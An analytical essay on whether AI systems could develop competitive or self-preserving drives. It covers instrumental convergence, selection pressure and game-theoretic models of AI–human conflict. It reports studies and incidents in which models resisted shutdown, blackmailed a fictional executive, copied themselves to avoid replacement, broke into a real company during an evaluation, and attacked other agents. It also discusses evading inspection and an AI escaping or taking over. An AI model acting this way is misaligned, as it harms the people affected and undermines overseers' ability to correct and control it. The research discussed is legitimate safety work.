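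The chess program is a weak example because it models only the board, not the possibility of being switched off. The zero-reward rule also doesn't always prevent resistance. Suppose an AI expects 0 points after shutdown, 0 if people catch it resisting, and 10 if it resists unnoticed. Even a 5% chance of success gives resistance an expected value of half a point. If the AI instead loses one point when caught, the expected value is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, and it lets people switch it off.

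In a discussion under Human Progress's newsletter edition of the essay, Boudry gave the example of an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. He said such a drone has no instinct for self-preservation. Another participant answered that it must still survive until it reaches the target. Boudry is right that the drone doesn't value survival for its own sake, but someone who tried to stop it halfway would meet the same resistance as if it did.

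So designers could probably remove much of the incentive by giving an AI short tasks with clear limits, but it is less certain that they will. Silver and Sutton want agents that adapt over months or years, and a company that wants an AI to run a business for a decade will have little use for one limited to five-minute goals.

Turner now warns that reward strengthens whatever internal circuits were active when it arrived. These may not amount to a wish for reward, so the reward doesn't simply specify what a trained system wants. He therefore argues that instrumental convergence depends on how an AI chooses its actions, not just on which plans would work. This weakens any argument that moves directly from a reward function to a power-seeking agent. It also means that a designer could write Boudry's conditions into the reward without the AI learning to care about them.

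### Can any machine compute such plans?

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a machine devoted to a single goal could not work out how to take over the world. He calculates that a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could compare that many options, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess.

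People and animals don't have to compare every option, because their many values, such as disgust, fear and affection, direct their attention to a few relevant ones. Heylighen thinks language models do something similar, since they choose continuations that resemble what people write. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because no plausible human plan would include it. In his view, forcing the model to judge every step only by how many paperclips it yields would remove this guidance and make it less intelligent.

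He also doubts that "removing all obstacles" could work as an instrumental goal. An AI that tried to protect paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds as well as people. Each remedy would create new problems; for example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but metal can rust.

Turner's theorem assumes an agent that can plan perfectly. Heylighen is right that no real agent can, and this counts against reading the theorem as a forecast. But machines can be good at something without perfect plans. Chess programs beat every human without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to estimate which positions were promising by playing against itself, and it needed no human values to narrow the search. The critic in a brain-like AI would likewise narrow the search by estimating which situations are promising.

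Instrumental goals can save computation. A family can build up savings without listing every possible emergency, because money helps with most of them. Similarly, an AI could learn that staying on and having spare computers usually helps it achieve its goals. It could also stop a person walking towards its off switch without removing every other possible obstacle.

Heylighen and Byrnes both think language models pick up fairly decent values from human text. They also agree that reinforcement learners exploit loopholes in their rewards, and Heylighen expects stronger pressure to maximise one value to make this worse. The two disagree about whether a system built to maximise one thing could become capable enough to be dangerous. The success of game-playing programs supports Byrnes's view that it could, but only in narrow, well-defined worlds. Nobody has shown that the same methods work as well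 in an open-ended one.

### What current systems have done

The tests below can help show whether an AI without a competitive drive will still act against people's wishes to pursue some other goal. They involve language models, which are not brain-like, so they can't show whether copying a brain passes on such a drive.

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for another. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. *Instrumental Convergence*, a secondary summary from the EA Crux Project, gives the same 79% rate for o3 and a rate above 90% for xAI's Grok 4.

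These models may have resisted shutdown in order to finish the problems, or because it was unclear which instruction took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind reran the test with a prompt stating that allowing the shutdown mattered more than completing the task, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, but not all of it.

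In a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers, Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Anthropic reported that in one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

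Boudry interprets this as role-play, because every detail of the story pointed towards blackmail and models trained on human writing can predict how such stories continue. One of Anthropic's results complicates that interpretation, because Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't rule out role-play, since a model can also write "this is real" as part of a story.

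Another result fits poorly with instrumental convergence. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 4 was told that its replacement would be more capable and share its values, and it still resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. An agent that wanted to survive only to achieve its goals should usually welcome a more capable replacement that shares them. It seems more likely that the model was imitating a frightened employee than reasoning about means and ends.

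In a 2025 lecture, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton drew a stronger conclusion from another test. He described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that its developers were going to replace it, and said it really didn't want them to shut it down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the story to an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email that revealed the plan to replace it and explained how it might copy itself.

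Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form sub-goals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people don't work like this, since someone you ask for coffee doesn't start collecting all the world's resources. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks a system can care about survival only if it has a fragile body that it must constantly maintain. He argues that survival must be the core goal rather than a sub-goal.

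Quanta Magazine's account undermines Hinton's claim that such systems "want to survive like we do" more than it undermines his argument about sub-goals. The researchers told the chatbot to care about renewable energy, and copying itself was a means to that end, though they made the means very easy to find. Even if Di Paolo is right about what real caring requires, Russell's coffee robot would press the button without caring in that sense. Mitchell herself warns that a system only playing a role could do catastrophic damage if it had access to someone's bank account.

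Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay concluded that current systems show no evidence of having developed their own goals. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

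This break-in resembles Omohundro's chess robot more closely than the blackmail test does. The agents were scored on a task, and they took something that belonged to someone else because it might help. They also cooperated on a large scale, which is hard to explain by an urge to beat one another. METR's finding about motive is less certain than the break-in itself, because an agent's messages and written reasoning are imperfect evidence of why it acts. If the finding is correct, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get information about their test, and the company's loss was a side effect.

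## Can rivalry in training or in the market make AI systems competitive?

Rivalry in training or in the market might make an AI system competitive even if nobody copies a brain. Many systems learn by playing against opponents. Zador and LeCun argue that machines have no survival instinct because they never evolved, but companies keep some AI systems and drop others, much as nature does with animals.

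### Selection among machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI after all. Natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets them all:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will want AI agents with different goals and skills.
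- Retention: each generation resembles the last. Developers modify old systems to make new ones, and they reuse designs and training data even when they start afresh.
- Differences in success: some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of the agents that work well, and rival developers imitate them.

Web browsers already evolve in this sense. People abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same underlying code as its rival Chrome.

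Hendrycks expects this process to favour AI agents with weak scruples. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. Suppose 1% of agents are of the first kind, which makes their odds against the others 1 to 99. If those odds grow by 20% each generation, then after n generations they are

(1/99) × 1.2ⁿ.

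The unscrupulous agents make up about 6% of the population after ten generations, become a majority after 26, and reach almost 99% after 50, although nobody planned this. Human generations take decades, but developers can replace software far more quickly.

Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", by which he means that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, and they don't need to know anything about genes to do this. Likewise, an AI that takes over a clerk's job acts selfishly even if it has no concept of a clerk. His argument could therefore be right even if no AI wants to beat anyone.

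He does expect selection to favour some traits that are more worrying. An owner will probably keep a system that runs half the office for longer than one that is easy to switch off. He also doubts that the processes that made animals cooperative would protect people. Animals help relatives and those who can return the favour, but humans would not be related to advanced AI systems and might have little to offer them. The systems could cooperate well with one another while neglecting humans.

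### Breeding and wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle animals, because breeders chose docile dogs and often killed those that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when no intelligent agent decides which individuals reproduce. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, so the two philosophers describe these systems as domesticated.

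The 20% example shows how much such decisions can matter. If the unscrupulous agents keep their commercial advantage but inspectors find and delete a quarter of them in each generation, their odds change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 per generation, and they gradually die out. If the inspectors find only a tenth of them, the factor is 1.08, and the agents reach a majority after 60 generations instead of 26. To stop them from spreading, the inspectors have to find at least one in six in each generation.

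Hendrycks doubts that inspection will work this well, because a system that understands how people select it can behave well while they are watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so hiding can't explain where the motives came from. This is a good answer to the idea of a deliberate plot, but inspectors can also miss a trait by accident. An agent that cheats only in rare situations will pass if they test only common ones.

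The two sides also disagree about how freely companies can choose safer AI. Hendrycks sees little difference between artificial and natural selection in industry, because a company that prefers a safer but less profitable AI may lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich point out that competing airlines have made flying much safer, under pressure from passengers and regulators. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well.

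Airlines are an encouraging example partly because their customers are themselves at risk if a plane is unsafe. But a company that buys a ruthless AI sales agent may be pleased with it, since it harms other people. In such cases, regulators would have to apply the pressure for safety that passengers put on airlines.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Domestication would end if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous, though they think highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Human control could also weaken gradually, as AI systems do more of the designing of their successors.

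### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Friederich and goes further. He argues that animals evolved a drive to dominate because they had to compete for food and other resources, whereas technologies survive by being useful to people. Training speeds this up, because developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train it to give more of the kinds those people like. He expects this to make models submissive or sycophantic rather than competitive, and warns that a chatbot may agree with a paranoid user and make the paranoia worse.

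Hendrycks and Heylighen predict much the same behaviour, including flattery, but Hendrycks counts flattery among the harmful traits that help an AI spread, because people may keep a system that only appears useful. Heylighen's description seems more accurate on whether an AI would want to defeat people, since a flatterer isn't trying to outrank anyone.

An AI can still be useful to one person by harming another. A company might value an AI because it ruins competitors. The number of rivals partly determines whether selection would then favour a real competitive drive.

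Suppose orchard robots normally pick ten fruits each, and the manufacturer makes the next generation by copying robots in proportion to their harvest. One robot has a drive to tip over other robots' baskets. This takes time, so it harvests only nine fruits, but it reduces one rival's harvest to five. If these are the only two robots in the orchard, the spiteful one has 9 of the 14 fruits, and its copies make up 64% of the next generation. With 100 robots, it has 9 of 994 fruits, and its share drops from 1% to 0.9%. The other 98 robots also benefit from the rival's loss, but they lose no picking time. A drive to harm rivals is therefore most likely to spread in markets with few competitors.

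### When competition produces cooperation

In a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the common fear that fierce competition would strip AI systems of everything people value. He argued that human kindness evolved under harsh competition because individuals who band together can beat those who fight alone. Even anger and envy have a role in his account, since anger leads people to punish cheats and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

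Millidge thinks a world of many competing AI systems could develop something similar, but only if the systems had roughly equal power and both sides could gain from a deal. They would also have to communicate, remember how others had treated them, and meet again.

A standard game shows why it matters whether players will meet again. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating always scores more. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability d of another, and that the other player cooperates until cheated, then never cooperates again. Cooperating throughout scores 3/(1 − d) points on average, while cheating throughout scores 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating scores more whenever d is above 1/2.

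AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, since they could have better memories and perhaps read one another's internal states. But a system much stronger than the rest would have less reason to cooperate. Millidge also thinks that rules such as "don't steal" exist partly because people can't calculate in each case whether stealing would benefit them. A system that could calculate this might never develop such values, even if it usually cooperated.

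Several commenters on the published talk doubted that the cooperation would include humans. One pointed to how humans, who cooperate with each other, have treated other animals. Millidge accepted that AI systems might leave humans out.

Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it is useful. As a child he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. He expects an AI that cooperates only for advantage to drop its allies just as readily. The same distinction applies to rivalry. An AI that has learned to attack because attacking helps it should stop when it no longer helps, but one with a competitive drive may go on attacking even when this harms its own interests.

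### Learning by self-play

In self-play, a system learns by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at chess. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. Within the game, this reward is as competitive as the orchard robot's F − G.

A chess program trained to win games will not necessarily want to win at anything else. Training strengthens whatever calculations lead to good moves, and a general wish to defeat others would not improve the program's score. The program also receives only chess positions and produces only chess moves, so it could not act on such a wish against the computer's owner.

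A language model could in principle apply more of what it learns from a game to other situations, because it can connect bluffing at cards with bargaining over a salary. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on two-player zero-sum games and found that their improved reasoning transferred widely. Self-play kept working because the opponent improved along with the learner, while training against a fixed opponent failed.

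If reasoning skill can transfer, perhaps motives can too, but better reasoning is not evidence that a model wants to win. To test for that motive, researchers could let the trained model choose between 5 points for each player and 4 points for itself with none for the other. A model that wants points should choose the first option, while one that wants to beat the other player should choose the second, which puts it four points ahead.

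A 2017 experiment at DeepMind shows how aggression can develop without any reward for winning. Joel Leibo and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents in a simple video game called Gathering. Agents earned one point for each apple they collected. They could also fire a beam at each other, and two hits removed an agent from the game for a while but earned no points. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly collected them peacefully, but when apples were scarce, they learned to fire more often.

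Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering. In a second game, Wolfpack, hunters got a larger reward if they caught their prey together, and larger networks led to more cooperation. The agents seem to have learned whatever behaviour was rewarded, and the more capable ones learned it better. They therefore learned to fire the beam in Gathering because it helped them get apples, which they were rewarded for collecting. Gathering is probably more relevant to brain-like AI than tests of language models are, because its agents learned everything from reward, though they were far simpler than a brain.

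### Language models in a world without food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents into a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but didn't tell the models to survive.

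In the harshest test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more except from each other. An agent that stood still could last for 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could roughly double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

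These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials. A single different result would then move a score by almost 17 points, so the ranking of the models means little. The difference between GPT-4o and the models that never attacked is harder to attribute to chance.

When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. A stable drive shouldn't depend so much on whether the situation is described as a game. One attacking agent also apologised to its victim and explained that it needed energy, which sounds more like a desperate character in a story than an agent that wants to win.

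Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival-oriented habits. They support this with a second test, in which they told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path led through lethal poison.

But the models behaved inconsistently across the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials and still walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1 mini never attacked, yet it usually refused to enter the poison. If a single survival instinct caused both behaviours, a model that attacked to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. The results look more like responses to particular prompts, shaped by what each model had learned in training.

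### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty people, who each commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the version that most of the audience chose. In one form of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

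Afterwards, the trained models competed with their untrained versions on new material. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for the models whose training included the comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
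| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts almost tripled, but in Llama's it fell by more than a quarter. Most of the other changes were small. "Moloch's bargain" means competitive success gained through bad behaviour, but Qwen's sales pitches became less honest and sold hardly any better. Real people judged 925 comparisons and preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of them, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers.

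The models became less honest despite instructions to be truthful. Training had altered the models themselves, so this was a learned habit and not just a response to the prompt. But it wasn't a competitive drive, because a model never saw the competing message while writing and could only make its own more attractive.

Dog breeders who select only for sales may get traits they never wanted, and the experiment shows a similar problem in AI training. El and Zou had complete control over which messages the models learned from, but the audience chose messages for their appeal and nobody removed the dishonest ones, so the models usually became more deceptive.

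### Competing well and refusing to cooperate

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared more than 800,000 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games from game theory. The models coordinated in similar ways and reasoned a similar number of moves ahead, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

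In the last round of a repeated game, the other player can no longer retaliate, so a player who cooperates only to avoid retaliation should cheat. If both players expect this, the same reasoning gives them a reason to cheat in every earlier round. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Google's newest models cooperated until the last round, then always cheated. The Anthropic models' behaviour looks like a trained habit of cooperating, while the Google models seem to respond to incentives. Either result could occur without a model wanting the other player to lose.

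Affonso attributes the differences between models to how developers train them, and finds that cooperation changes unpredictably from one version to the next. Comparing finished models can't identify which part of the training is responsible. But leading language models share much the same basic architecture, so architecture is unlikely to explain a 48-fold difference in cooperation.

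## When would a competitive AI become an adversary of humanity?

A competitive AI would become an adversary of humanity only if it saw humans as rivals and accepted no limits on the contest. Both sides would also have to want the same scarce thing, and the AI would have to gain more by fighting for it than by bargaining. A competitive drive alone isn't enough. Plenty of people love winning and harm nobody, because tennis or sales targets satisfy the urge.

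### Who counts as a rival

A competitive drive can have a narrow target. In Dayu Lin's experiments, male mice worked harder for access to a male that habitually lost than to an undefeated one. An AI that learned to enjoy winning through play against other programs might care only about beating programs.

Whether a competitive AI becomes an adversary also depends on what it wants to win. If it loves winning at chess, its owners can find it opponents. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that refusing an AI something so easy to provide needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. An AI that wants to outrank humanity as a whole would be much harder to satisfy, because it and humanity can't both rank first.

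In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Spite can be directed at everyone, at a particular group, or at those who seem to have done wrong. They note that few humans generally want to do serious harm to others, while the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. If an AI inherited the human pattern, it might live peacefully with people until they did something it considered wrong, such as retraining it against its will.

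### A simple model of rivalry

The strength of a competitive drive can be written as a single number, b:

U = own gain − b × rival's gain.

U is how much the AI values an outcome. When b = 0, the AI is self-interested and ignores what happens to its rival. When b = 1, it cares only about the difference between its own result and its rival's, like the orchard robot rewarded with F − G.

Suppose humans offer a deal worth 3 to the AI and 5 to themselves. The AI values it at 3 − 5b, so it refuses if b is above 0.6, even though it gives up a gain of 3. Now suppose the AI can sabotage a project by giving up 1, which makes humans lose 4. The AI values this at −1 + 4b, so it chooses sabotage if b is above 0.25. An AI with a b of 0.3 would accept the deal and carry out the sabotage.

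A self-interested AI accepts the deal and never spends resources on sabotage that gains it nothing beyond the harm to humans. But it would take resources worth 2 to itself even if humans lost 50 as a result, because it gives their loss no weight. This is the danger of an AI that seeks resources as a means to other goals. People could in principle prevent the taking by offering the AI slightly more than 2. They would have to offer a competitive AI more, because whatever people keep makes the deal less attractive to it.

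### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states would go to war when war destroys things that both sides want. He argues that two mechanisms can explain it. The states may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain that both prefer to war. He finds a third explanation, a prize that can't be divided, less convincing.

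In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this approach to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Suppose an AI and a human state are competing for a pot of resources worth 1. War would destroy 20% of the pot, and each side has a 50% chance of winning what remains. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting, so the AI's share could be anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

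A competitive drive narrows this range. If the AI has a b of 1 and the state has a b of 0, the AI will fight unless it gets more than half, which leaves shares between 0.5 and 0.6. If both have a b of 1, each insists on more than half and no split can satisfy both, so human rivalry matters too. As long as humans care only about their own share, some bargain remains possible in this model however large the AI's b is, though the range becomes very small as b grows.

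*The puzzle of war*, an explainer on Fearon's model, adds "unreasonable" preferences to Fearon's causes of war, and a competitive drive would be such a preference. But Fearon's causes could lead to war even if neither side had a competitive drive (b = 0 for both).

**Private information.** If the AI and the state each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war. These add up to 1.12, more than the total available to divide, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because nobody has fought an AI before, and scores on multiple-choice tests don't show who would win a war. Both sides could also bluff. Only the AI would know its b. A state that wrongly believed b was 0 might offer a share of 0.45, which an AI with a b of 1 would reject.

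**Commitment.** Goldstein worries about shifts in power, because AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. Suppose the pot produces 1 every year for ten years. If the state attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to it. If the state waits a year, the AI's chance of winning rises to 80%. From then on the AI can insist on at least 0.64 a year, leaving the state no more than 0.36. Even if the AI gives the state everything in the first year, the state gets at most 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 by waiting, so it does better by attacking now.

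The state and the AI would both prefer a permanent split of 0.6 for the state and 0.4 for the AI to war now. Over ten years, the split is worth 6 to the state and 4 to the AI, while war now is worth only 2.4 to the AI. But nothing would force the AI to keep the agreement once it is stronger, which gives the state a reason to attack now. An AI that foresees this attack also has a reason to strike first.

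Some bargains would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to improve would shift some power to the AI.

**Indivisible stakes.** A competitive drive can create a prize that can't be divided, even where material interests could be, because two sides can't both hold first place. An off switch is also hard to divide, since one that works only half the time would be a poor compromise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives Fearon's reasons for doubting that indivisibility usually prevents a settlement. He points out that the parties can trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. A human state might, for example, give an AI more computing power in return for accepting an off switch.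 Drawing lots is less promising here because the loser would have to hand over control, and a strong loser could refuse.

### Limits on a fight

Wars often stop short of total destruction because enemies recognise the same limits. Goldstein takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a coastline is a natural stopping place because both sides can see when someone crosses it. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it would gain nothing from a rule against bombing cities.

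Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both keep to limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A self-interested AI will respect the limits if it expects humans to do so, because it then gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get from total war.

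With a competitive drive, the AI values mutual restraint at 0.4 − 0.4b and breaking the limits at 0.3. So if b is above 0.25, it breaks the limits even when it is sure humans will keep them. A fairly weak drive is enough to make agreed limits useless in this game. This is worrying because athletes and companies compete safely largely by accepting rules.

### Spite between AI systems

A fight between two AI systems could also harm people, even if neither system regards them as a rival. Macé and his co-authors are mainly concerned with such conflicts. Spite makes them more likely because a spiteful system counts the other side's losses as a gain. Damage to the other side makes war seem less bad, and leaving that side with a smaller share makes victory more rewarding. Spite could also prevent AI systems that share human values from forming alliances against those that don't.

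They describe four ways in which training might produce spite:

- Spite can work as a threat. If others know that an AI will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands.
- Harming others can lead directly to reward, for instance when developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to the rest.
- The AI can learn it from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
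- A useful habit can spread to situations where it no longer makes sense. Human vengeance may have evolved to deter attackers, but people often take revenge that deters nobody.

The first of these follows from the relative-gain model. If a deal creates 8 points to share, an AI with a b of 0 will accept almost any share, while an AI with a b of 1 holds out for more than 4. An AI known to be competitive therefore gets better offers, but when others don't know about its competitive drive, the drive causes deals to fail.

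Training can also fail to show how harshly an AI would retaliate. Suppose all the agents threaten endless punishment for a single betrayal. If the threat works, no agent betrays another and the punishment never happens, so training cannot make it milder. The first betrayal after release could trigger a response that the developers have never seen.

To reduce the risk, Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their own scores instead of their rank, replacing some zero-sum games with other tasks, and removing spiteful examples from the training data. They aren't confident that these measures would work on an AI that had already failed to learn the goals its developers intended. An AI known to be less spiteful might receive worse offers from its competitors, but they expect this effect to be small because competitors will rarely know how spiteful it is.

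### Making peace pay through trade

The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law currently pushes humans and AI towards conflict, because it treats an AI as property that its owner can delete or reprogram. An AI with its own goals would therefore have a reason to disempower humans before they could do this, and humans would have a reason to act first.

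They model this as a single round of the cooperate-or-cheat game described earlier, with attacking in place of cheating and every payoff multiplied by 1,000. A lone attacker gets 5,000 points. Attacking scores more whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 points each, instead of the 3,000 each would have received if neither had attacked.

Threats of punishment wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted. A contract not to attack would fail too, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would be enough, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

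One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal that small. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, an AI gains more from trading once it has made 1,667 trades.

A competitive drive weakens this incentive. Each trade is worth only 3 − 3b to the AI, but a successful attack is still worth 5,000 because it leaves humans with nothing. An AI with a b of 0.5 would need 3,334 trades to prefer peace, and one with a b of 0.9 would need 16,667. With a b of 1, no number of equal trades would be enough. If humans offered better terms, such as 4 points for the AI and 2 for themselves, even an AI with a b of 1 would prefer peace after about 2,500 trades.

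The simple model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just mean more trades. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of 3-point trades is worth only 300 points. The case for peace therefore depends on trades being very frequent, very valuable, or made with a patient AI. It also requires trust, because attacking is still the best response to an attack even after the AI has rights.

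According to Salib and Goldstein, a stronger AI would still gain from trade with people for quite a long time. Even an AI that does everything better than people might leave them to maintain its servers so that it can spend its limited computing power on something more valuable. It would lose this reason to trade if its computing power were not limited, or if people used up energy that it needed more than their work.

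Rights could also help an AI become strong enough to stop needing humans. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to those rights, including a ban on the AI improving its own capabilities without human oversight. The ban would help if regulators could enforce it, but it would require the AI to make concessions on self-improvement, an issue on which Goldstein himself sees no obvious compromise.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

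The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want to make AI systems easier to buy off. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose training an AI so that each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before. The formula they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With α at 0.01, $100 is worth about 0.63, and the wealth of the whole universe is worth no more than 1. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

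Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. To stop an AI that maximises its expected resources, humans would have to offer more than half the universe. The risk-averse AI would accept about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would pay, because 0.51 × u(394) is slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. The offer fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, so Thornley and MacAskill don't expect it to restrain an extremely powerful AI.

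The proposal to pay AIs works for many goals because money helps with most of them, but a drive to defeat humans is an exception. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and success is worth 1 to the AI plus an extra satisfaction s from winning. Rebellion is then worth 0.5 × (1 + s), while a payment that is worth at most 1 and arrives with 51% probability is worth at most 0.51. If s is above 0.02, the AI rebels whatever humans offer. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, s would have to be above 0.98. A reliable record of payment would therefore do more to restrain a competitive AI than a higher salary.

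Byrnes has a different objection, which is that even a risk-averse superintelligence might choose to escape. Suppose a company asks it how to stop another company's AI from destroying the world. It could give honest advice, or escape and try to deal with the threat itself. If escaping has a 50% chance of success, honest advice is the better choice only if it is more than 50% likely to work, and Byrnes thinks the problem is probably too hard for that. The company also can't fix this by promising to pay only if the advice works, because if the advice fails, there might be nobody left to withhold the payment.

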